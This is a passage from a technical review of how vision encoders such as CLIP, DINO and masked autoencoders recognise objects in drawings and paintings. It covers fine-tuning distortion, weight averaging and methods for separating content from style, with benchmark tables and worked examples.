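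Photographs evidently still teach some features that help with drawings, because a model that starts with more natural images needs far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the text encoder, which has had little chance to learn what "a drawing of a clock" should match if it was trained without drawings. Retraining the classifier on a few renditions, as Shi and colleagues do, would help to show how much of the loss comes from the image embeddings.

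Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted images with fine-grained texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, which connects their result to an older explanation. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape, and that increasing their reliance on shape improves robustness. Such a network would do poorly on drawings because they lack the texture it uses. But the cue a network relies on can depend on the test and the training objective. Vaze and colleagues found that an ImageNet ResNet-50 groups simple rendered objects by shape. In the coloured-shapes test of Shi and colleagues, self-supervised encoders kept much more information about shape than supervised ones when colour was enough to predict the label.

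### Unseen styles and unseen combinations

Web-scale training data contains so many styles that it is hard to know which ones are new to an encoder. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, control which styles a model sees by adding selected DomainNet images to a base set of mostly natural photographs. They divide the object classes into two groups and always test on the second group in one chosen style. For example, they test whether a model that has seen photographs of cats and dogs, plus sketches of cats, can recognise sketches of dogs.

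The table gives zero-shot accuracy on sketches for CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The training sets are of comparable size.

| Training images in addition to photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the tested classes (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other classes | 19.2 |
| Four other styles, all classes | 30.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of other classes | 28.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of all classes | 44.3 |

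Training CLIP on clipart, paintings, infographics and quick doodles improves its accuracy on sketches by about 11 points, even when the training data contains no DomainNet sketches. This is evidence that variety itself helps, beyond direct exposure to the test style. Accuracy is still 14 points lower than when CLIP is trained on sketches of the tested classes. The corresponding gap for clipart is 9 points.

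Sketches of other classes do not help, and slightly reduce accuracy when the model has also seen the other styles. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was using a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of the first group of classes, the model can learn that a sketch probably belongs to that group. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% for training without the other styles and from 28.1% to 36.9% for training with them.

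This failure shows why representing class and style in separable directions does not always make a classifier robust to distribution shift. If an embedding records style, a classifier can use it, and training encourages this when style predicts class in the training set. A classifier could not use style if the embedding were invariant to it. Uselis and colleagues' theorem about unseen combinations excludes this problem by assuming that classifiers trained on different combinations agree.

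Even encoders trained on varied images fail on quick doodles. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to how the network represents doodles, which shares too few features with how it represents other renditions of the same objects.

They also trained supervised classifiers on the same mixtures. More varied styles made these classifiers more robust too, but CLIP was consistently better. This conflicts with Fang and colleagues' finding that language supervision adds little or nothing. The results may differ because Fang and colleagues' direct comparison used only ImageNet images, almost all of them photographs. A training objective can do little to connect drawings with photographs if the training set has hardly any drawings. If the set has several styles, the objective and the captions may affect how well the encoder connects them.

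Distillation also shows that an encoder's accuracy on drawings and paintings depends on more than its training images. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* describes Proteus, which trains a small student network to reproduce DINOv2's embeddings using only ImageNet's photographs. The ViT-B student scores 63.4% on ImageNet-R and 51.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 63.9% and 50.5% for the ViT-B version of DINOv2. DINO, trained on the same photographs without a pretrained teacher, scores 37.0% and 25.5%.

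An encoder can therefore learn to handle renditions from photographs alone, if the training targets are right. In the Proteus case, those targets came from a teacher network trained on 142 million images, so varied data still played a part. But the teacher's robustness to drawings can be transferred through the way it represents photographs. Robustness in this case depends on the combination of images and targets, and the objective determines the targets.

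Training data explains the large gap between ImageNet-trained and web-trained encoders better than it explains differences among encoders trained on similarly varied images. Kempf and colleagues find that, among the latter, results differ by training objective. A decisive comparison would be to train encoders with each of the five objectives on the same web-scale collection, with a known share of renditions.

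### Features of robust CLIP encoders

Varied training data makes CLIP robust, but this doesn't explain how its embeddings differ from those of less robust networks. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) compared 16 robust CLIP encoders with less robust networks of the same architectures. The less robust networks included supervised ImageNet classifiers, CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and CLIP models trained on Fang and colleagues' captioned ImageNet photographs.

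They found that most of the robust encoders have outlier features, meaning a few entries in the embedding that are far larger than the rest. They measured this with kurtosis:

kurtosis = average over entries of [(entry − mean) / standard deviation]⁴.

An embedding whose entries follow a bell curve has a kurtosis of about 3. One with 99 zeros and a single non-zero entry has a kurtosis of about 98, because kurtosis raises each entry's deviation from the mean to the fourth power, which lets one extreme value dominate. The robust encoders often had a kurtosis far above 3, while networks trained only on ImageNet had values close to 3. Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered both kurtosis and robustness.

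Large embedding entries affect the class scores only if the classifier uses them, so Crabbé and colleagues looked for directions that account for much of the embedding and strongly affect those scores. Every robust CLIP encoder had at least one such direction that stood out from the rest. Fine-tuned models had weaker versions, so these directions distinguish robust models less clearly than outlier features do.

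The number of concepts an encoder represents was a worse indicator of robustness. Robust CLIP encoders represented many concepts, but so did the non-robust CLIP encoders trained on captioned ImageNet photographs. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that language supervision adds concepts to the embedding without making it robust, which agrees with Fang and colleagues' experiment.

Outlier features could help identify robust encoders whose training data is secret, but the study does not show that they cause robustness. They could be a by-product of long training on large web collections. Crabbé and colleagues also did not test whether the features respond to object class, rendition style or neither, so their finding does not explain how robust encoders keep style from interfering with class.

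Robustness results depend on the choice of benchmark. One study calculated effective robustness using the Flickr collection as a second reference alongside ImageNet, and found that none of the models tested, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. A model's measured robustness depends partly on how closely the reference data resembles its training data.

### Why accuracy cannot identify invariance

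In the two-dimensional example from the introduction, a classifier can recognise sketches perfectly if the representation is invariant to style or if it keeps style on a separate axis. Accuracy therefore cannot show which arrangement an encoder uses, whether the classifier is trained on photographs, as in the usual ImageNet-R test, or on renditions, as with the retrained head of Shi and colleagues.

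DINOv2 and DINOv3 recognise objects across many styles, but they are not invariant to style. Showing this requires measuring style as well as object recognition. DINOv2's 81.1% accuracy on ImageNet-R would by itself be compatible with an embedding that largely ignores style, but Li and colleagues found that its nearest neighbours on DomainNet usually share the query's domain. DINOv3 does well on the Toronto line drawings, though linear probes can still recover artistic style from its embeddings.

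## Intervention studies: fine-tuning and deliberate removal of style

A linear probe leaves the encoder unchanged, but many practitioners fine-tune the encoder on labelled images, which usually raises accuracy on images like those in the training set. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning can also lower accuracy on drawings and paintings, sometimes by a large margin.

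### How fine-tuning can distort an embedding

Kumar and colleagues analyse a network with two linear layers. An encoder B turns an input x into features Bx, and a head v turns the features into a score, v·Bx. If r is the error on one training image, a small gradient step changes the encoder by an amount proportional to

r v xᵀ.

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training image x, then xᵀu = 0, so training never changes the encoder's response to u. Training does change the head, and the network applies the new head to every image, including images that vary along u.

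As a small example of this effect, suppose photographs vary only along a coordinate x₁, while drawings also vary along a second coordinate x₂. The correct score is x₁ + x₂, which is positive for clocks and negative for butterflies. The pretrained encoder outputs b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so it already gives the correct score. The head multiplies this output by v. The training set contains a clock photo at (1, 0) with score 1 and a butterfly photo at (−1, 0) with score −1.

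A linear probe keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and learns v = 1, which is correct for both photographs and drawings. Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until vb₁ = 1. With very small steps, v² and b₁² change by equal amounts, so the starting value of v determines their final values. The table gives the results for three starting values of v.

| Starting v | Final b₁ | Final b₂ | Final v | Clock drawing at (−0.9, 1), correct score 0.1 | Butterfly drawing at (−1.5, 1), correct score −0.5 |
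|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 | −0.11 | −0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 | 1.95 | 1.35 |

All three networks score both photographs perfectly. The network that starts from 0 underweights the second coordinate and misclassifies the clock drawing, while the one that starts from 3 overweights that coordinate and misclassifies the butterfly drawing. Only the network that starts with the linear probe's head classifies both drawings correctly, because it has no error to correct and fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues propose training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network.

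Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the squared error E for out-of-distribution images:

√E ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

Here w is the correct linear rule and k is the number of features. The quantity φ measures how far the starting head is from the best head, and ε measures how far the pretrained encoder is from the best encoder. The angle θ compares the directions the encoder responds to with those missing from the training set, and σ is positive only if the test images vary in every direction. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it. It is trivial when ε is large, because the bracket is then negative.

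The theorem does not strictly apply to real encoders. ImageNet has 1.3 million training photographs, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the photographs probably span every direction in pixel space. Kumar and colleagues suggest extending the theory so that the number of network weights takes the place of the number of pixels. Until someone does, the evidence for the mechanism in deep networks is experimental.

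### Accuracy on photographs and renditions

Kumar and colleagues compared the three procedures on ten distribution shifts. They used a CLIP ViT-B for ImageNet and its variants, and a ResNet-50 with various kinds of pretraining for the rest. The table below gives accuracy in per cent. Its ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch figures for probing followed by fine-tuning come from *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023). The DomainNet models were trained on sketches.

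| Test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, mean of 6 datasets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Out-of-distribution, mean of 10 datasets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| DomainNet photographs | 55.3 | 87.2 | 86.8 |
| DomainNet paintings | 50.3 | 74.5 | 75.9 |
| DomainNet clipart | 60.9 | 77.3 | 79.5 |

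Out of distribution, a fully fine-tuned model scores on average 7 points lower than a linear probe. The gap is 18 points on ImageNet-R and 32 points on DomainNet, when a model trained on sketches has to recognise photographs. Distribution shift does not explain all of the DomainNet gap, since the training set has only about 20,000 images and the fine-tuned model also scores 5 points lower than the probe on new sketches.

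The cases where fine-tuning beats the probe fit the theory. One is CIFAR-10.1 (92.3% against 82.7%), a test set collected in almost the same way as its training set. Another is Living-17 with a weaker version of MoCo as the encoder, where fine-tuning scores 71% out of distribution and the probe 66%. Choosing the stopping point using out-of-distribution test data favours fine-tuning, but even then fine-tuning averaged only 61.3%, against the probe's 67.1%.

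Direct measurements of the embeddings support the mechanism less clearly. In the linear theory, fine-tuning does not change the encoder's response to directions outside the training data. In the real networks, the embeddings of out-of-distribution images moved almost as far as those of in-distribution images (0.0167 against 0.0188 on Living-17, and 1.60 against 2.08 on DomainNet). On one dataset of satellite images, the out-of-distribution embeddings moved further. Starting from a trained probe greatly reduced the movement of both, to about 0.002 on DomainNet. The experiments therefore support the advice to start from a good head more strongly than the claim that the embeddings of unfamiliar images do not move.

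### Weight averaging and fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

CLIP has a usable head before any fine-tuning, since its text encoder supplies one. With that head and no further training, the same ViT-B scores 77.6% on ImageNet-R, more than any of the three procedures in the table. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, keep much of this advantage by averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models:

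θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where θ₀ holds the original weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned weights, and α is usually 0.5. They call the method WiSE-FT. It adds nothing to the cost of running the model, because the result is a single network. The table gives accuracies in per cent for a CLIP ViT-L, a larger network.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with text-encoder head | 76.6 | 89.0 | 60.9 |
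| Linear probe | 85.2 | 85.3 | 58.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 79.8 | 57.9 |
| Average of original and probe heads | 83.7 | 89.6 | 63.0 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 86.8 | 89.4 | 64.7 |

The averaged network outperforms both of the networks it combines on all three test sets. This is easy to explain for two heads on the same frozen encoder, because averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the two heads make different mistakes. The original head gives its top class a wider lead on most of the shifted datasets, and the probe does so on ImageNet photographs, so the average tends to follow whichever head is more reliable on that dataset.

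Averaging whole networks is harder to justify, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points gives accuracy no better than chance. Averaging apparently works here because fine-tuning starts at θ₀ and stays in a region where accuracy remains high along the straight line between the two sets of weights, though Wortsman and colleagues do not settle the reason.

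The method also works on encoders trained without captions. With a vision transformer pretrained on JFT-300M, Google's labelled image collection, an α of 0.8 raised accuracy on shifted data by 2.2 points over the fine-tuned model and lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.2 points. For self-supervised encoders that have no ready-made classification head, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages a linear-probe model with the model fine-tuned from it.

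*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) changes the loss instead. Its method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a clock" and continues CLIP's contrastive training on the images and these captions, updating both encoders. Its accuracy averages 60.2% over five ImageNet shifts, compared with 54.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 60.5% for probing followed by fine-tuning. When all three methods use weight averaging, FLYP reaches 63.2%, ordinary fine-tuning 61.3%, and probing followed by fine-tuning 61.8%.

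It is unclear why matching the pretraining loss helps. Accuracy falls if the text encoder stays frozen, and also if both encoders train with cross-entropy. The gain cannot come from the captions that pair a photograph with the words "a painting of", which might teach the model to disregard style, because FLYP performs just as well when every caption uses the template "a photo of".

*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) lists results for renditions separately. The table combines them with the original model's scores from *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples*. All rows are for CLIP ViT-B.

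| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with text-encoder head | 68.3 | 77.6 | 48.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 65.6 | 45.1 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 71.4 | 49.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 75.1 | 51.6 |

Full fine-tuning scores 65.6% on ImageNet-R here but only 52.4% in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, although accuracy on photographs is nearly the same. The starting head may explain much of the difference. Kumar and colleagues' theory concerns heads that start random or at zero, whereas Goyal and colleagues start even ordinary fine-tuning from the text encoder's head, as later work often does. Training settings also matter. Wortsman and colleagues found that changing the learning rate could shift ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but accuracy under distribution shift by 8, so one cannot choose the robust setting from accuracy on photographs alone.

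### What has held up since

Recent work still treats these methods as strong baselines. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares against FLYP and reuses most of its settings. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) confirms that weight averaging helps on DomainNet, where CLIP is accurate without fine-tuning, but finds no benefit on iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera images on which the original CLIP does poorly. Wortsman and colleagues had reported a gain on iWildCam, so the evidence conflicts for tasks where the original model is weak. Weight averaging looks dependable for common objects in drawings and paintings, where CLIP is strong.

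*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) measures how far fine-tuning rearranges CLIP's embeddings. It uses centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two encoders arrange a set of images identically apart from rotation and overall scale. The score between the original and fine-tuned encoders is 0.40, and weight averaging raises it to 0.83.

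They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the original embeddings. It learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each embedding as a combination of a few of them. After fine-tuning, only 19% of the original dictionary features remain active, and the dictionary's reconstruction error exceeds the total variance of the embeddings. With weight averaging, 43% remain active. A harmless rotation of the embeddings would also lower these percentages, but it would leave the alignment score at 1, so fine-tuning must have done more than rotate them.

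A much simpler intervention penalises the squared distance between each image's old and new embeddings. This keeps the alignment at 1.00, although the encoder still replaces a third of its active features. Morelli and colleagues report that such penalties alone recover most of the robustness. Their own method also penalises features that were inactive before fine-tuning, and it matches or exceeds earlier methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions. If the simple penalty recovers most of the robustness, preserving the overall arrangement of the embeddings probably matters more than preserving particular features.

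All these comparisons use CLIP, mostly the ViT-B released in 2021, so they do not show how much DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 would lose. Kumar and colleagues do, however, expect the gap between probing and fine-tuning to grow as pretrained features improve.

### Does the encoder fail, or the head?

As the benchmark comparisons showed, a head trained on photos can lose accuracy on renditions even when the encoder stays the same. The ViT-L loses 3.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.2 on ImageNet-Sketch this way. Full fine-tuning, which also changes the encoder, loses another 5.5 points on ImageNet-R and 0.8 on ImageNet-Sketch.

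Two papers from 2022 make a stronger case that poor robustness comes from the last layer rather than the encoder. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson studied networks that had learned a misleading cue, such as the water behind waterbirds. They kept the encoder and retrained only the last layer on a small set of images where the cue didn't predict the class. This worked as well as far more elaborate ways of training the whole network. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski refitted the last layer using labelled images from the new domain. Accuracy on that domain rose so much that they argued ordinary training may already learn good enough features, leaving the last layer as the bottleneck.

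Both results depend on labelled images that break the old pattern, and a photo-trained classifier has no such images. The results also do not show whether photographs and drawings share a class direction, because a head fitted only to sketches would succeed even in the swapped arrangement of the introductory example. A stricter test would require a single head to work on both photographs and drawings.

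A new head cannot always repair a distorted encoder either. In the small case above, fine-tuning from v = 0 leaves an encoder that outputs 1.27x₁ + x₂. This maps the clock drawing at (−0.9, 1) to −0.14, on the butterfly side, and multiplying by any positive v leaves it there. A real embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so a distinction lost in one may survive in others. One could test this by fitting new heads to renditions on CLIP's encoder before and after fine-tuning and comparing their accuracy.

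### Masked autoencoders

The warning against fine-tuning depends on the pretrained embedding already being good for classification. MAE's low probe scores on both photographs and renditions showed that its embedding is not. In the terms of Kumar and colleagues' theorem, ε is large and the lower bound is uninformative. Their experiment with the weaker MoCo encoder is consistent with this. Both procedures did worse than they did with good features, but fine-tuning did better than the probe.

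MAE gains more from fine-tuning. Shekhar and colleagues' probes showed that fine-tuning gathers class information into MAE's last layer, and in Lowe and colleagues' clustering study MAE was the only self-supervised encoder that fine-tuning improved on every group of datasets. Kaiming He and colleagues found that fine-tuned MAEs do much better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch than the probe figures suggest, and that larger networks do better still. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a fine-tuned MAE will perform on drawings. Still, fine-tuning on photographs alone does not directly train the network to treat a drawn clock like a photographed one.

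Fu, Dong and Meng (2025), in *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, show how weak the connection is before fine-tuning. They pretrained an MAE on photographs of 100 ImageNet classes and tested linear probes on copies repainted with AdaIN, the method behind the Toronto images. After 1,600 passes through the data, the probes were 70.3% accurate on the photographs and 12.6% accurate on the repainted copies.

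Fu and colleagues also argue that long pretraining harms generalisation, because accuracy on the repainted images peaked at 13.2% after 1,000 passes and then fell. This is weak evidence that the encoder was replacing general features with texture, since the fall was only 0.7 points, and accuracy on photographs had nearly stopped rising by then and also slipped slightly at the end.

### Training MAE with repainted pairs

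To make MAE less dependent on style, Fu and colleagues developed a hybrid method called HyGDL. AdaIN repaints each training image in a randomly chosen style. As in DINO, a student encoder, which receives the repainted image, learns from a teacher, which receives the original. The first loss, 2 − 2cos(student embedding, teacher embedding), is lowest when the student's embedding of the repainted image points in the same direction as the teacher's embedding of the original.

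In the simplest version, the content direction for an image is the normalised average of the two embeddings. Projecting an embedding onto this direction gives its content part, and the remainder is its style part. A decoder then receives features from a masked copy of the original, together with a style part. It must reconstruct the original when given the original's style part, and the repainted version when given that version's style part. The second task penalises features that still carry the original's style.

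This definition always puts content and style at right angles, so the right angle is not a finding about the encoder. The losses also conflict, because the better the student matches the teacher, the less style remains for the decoder to use. If the two embeddings have a cosine of 0.8, the style part is √((1 − 0.8)/2) ≈ 0.32 times as long as an embedding. At a cosine of 0.98, it is only 0.1 times as long. The version in the main experiments replaces the single direction with two directions computed from a whole batch.

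Fu and colleagues tested the method on PACS, which has seven object classes in four styles, and on part of DomainNet. They pretrained small vision transformers from scratch on some styles, fine-tuned them with labels, and tested them on the remaining styles. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "MAE with AdaIN" adds repainted images to ordinary MAE training without separating content from style.

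| Test images | SimCLR v2 | MAE with AdaIN | HyGDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS photographs | 67.5 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| PACS art | 43.6 | 46.6 | 55.4 |
| PACS cartoons | 54.5 | 53.8 | 59.1 |
| PACS sketches | 34.7 | 39.9 | 40.7 |
| DomainNet clipart, infographics and quick doodles | 23.1 | 22.6 | 29.3 |
| DomainNet photographs, paintings and sketches | 28.6 | 21.8 | 26.1 |

In every row, the design improves on simply adding repainted images, but the gain on PACS sketches is under one point. AdaIN leaves outlines mostly in place, so it gives the model little training on images that consist only of outlines. In the last row, where training used clipart, infographics and doodles, ordinary contrastive learning does better. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the doodles, which contain too little detail for the model to learn much from reconstructing them. Starting from ImageNet pretraining matters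 more than any of these differences. CycleMAE, an earlier method that does so, averages 71.4% on PACS, compared with 58.1% for HyGDL.

The choice of style images also matters. In the single-direction version, repainting with PACS art gave an average of 56.9%, while repainting with photographs or cartoons gave 50.4%. The main results appear to use the art images even when art is the test style. If so, the encoder had already seen unlabelled examples of that style.

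The ablations are hard to rely on. All five numbers in the row for removing the second reconstruction task match those in a row elsewhere in the paper for a different loss weight, so at least one row is probably a copying error. And because the final classifier uses the whole encoder, its accuracy does not show whether the content part alone represents object class.

### Giving style its own block

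*CLEAR* (Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard, 2025) keeps style but stores it separately from content. It uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a set of random variables and reconstructs the image from them. One block of variables is for content and the other is for style. Training requires class labels but no style labels.

For each image, let P be its total similarity to other images of the same class in the batch, and N its total similarity to images of other classes. The two added losses are

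−log [P / (P + N)] for the content block, and −log [N / (P + N)] for the style block.

The first loss is lower when images of one class lie close together in the content block. The second swaps the roles of the pairs, so it is higher when the style block groups images by class. If P is 3 and N is 1, the first loss is 0.29 and the second is 1.39.

Sun and colleagues prove that the second loss exceeds I − log n, where I is the mutual information between the style block and the class label and n is the number of images in the batch. They present this as a guarantee that minimising the loss removes class information. But with seven classes, I is at most log 7, so for any batch of at least seven images the bound is zero or negative and holds whatever the style block contains, which means that support for the method has to come from its results.

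Content and style separate well on simple images. Sun and colleagues score separation by how much more the average content variable reveals about class than the average style variable does, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score is 0.46 for coloured digits, 0.40 for faces and 0.31 for digits with altered strokes and backgrounds, but only 0.11 for PACS, the one dataset with real differences in rendition. Part of that drop may come from averaging over 64 variables instead of 8 to 32, which leaves less of the same information in each variable. On the altered digits, removing the style-block loss lowers the score only from 0.31 to 0.27, so most of the separation comes from the ordinary contrastive loss.

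Classifiers trained on the content block generally perform better on unseen combinations of class and style than a convolutional network of the same design trained directly on the labels. The advantage levels off as each class appears in more styles during training, because the convolutional network also improves. The images are at most 64 pixels wide, and the study does not apply the method to a large pretrained encoder.

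### When a later task needs style

Removing style makes an encoder less useful for tasks that depend on it, such as searching an art collection or detecting altered images. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that texture helps with fine-grained classification, but they test no task that needs style, so the size of the loss with HyGDL is unknown. Ordinary fine-tuning on class labels has a similar but milder effect. In the clustering study, it lowered every self-supervised encoder's agreement with artform. Training a new head on a frozen encoder avoids the problem because it leaves the embedding unchanged for other uses.

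CLEAR encodes an image as a content block and a style block. Sun and colleagues can combine the content block of one image with the style block of another and decode a plausible mixture, at least for digits and faces. But without style labels, the method can identify style only as what varies within a class. If every giraffe in the training set is a cartoon, being a cartoon helps to predict the class "giraffe". The style-block loss then discourages the encoder from storing that feature in the style block, and nothing in the content-block loss prevents the encoder from storing it in the content block.
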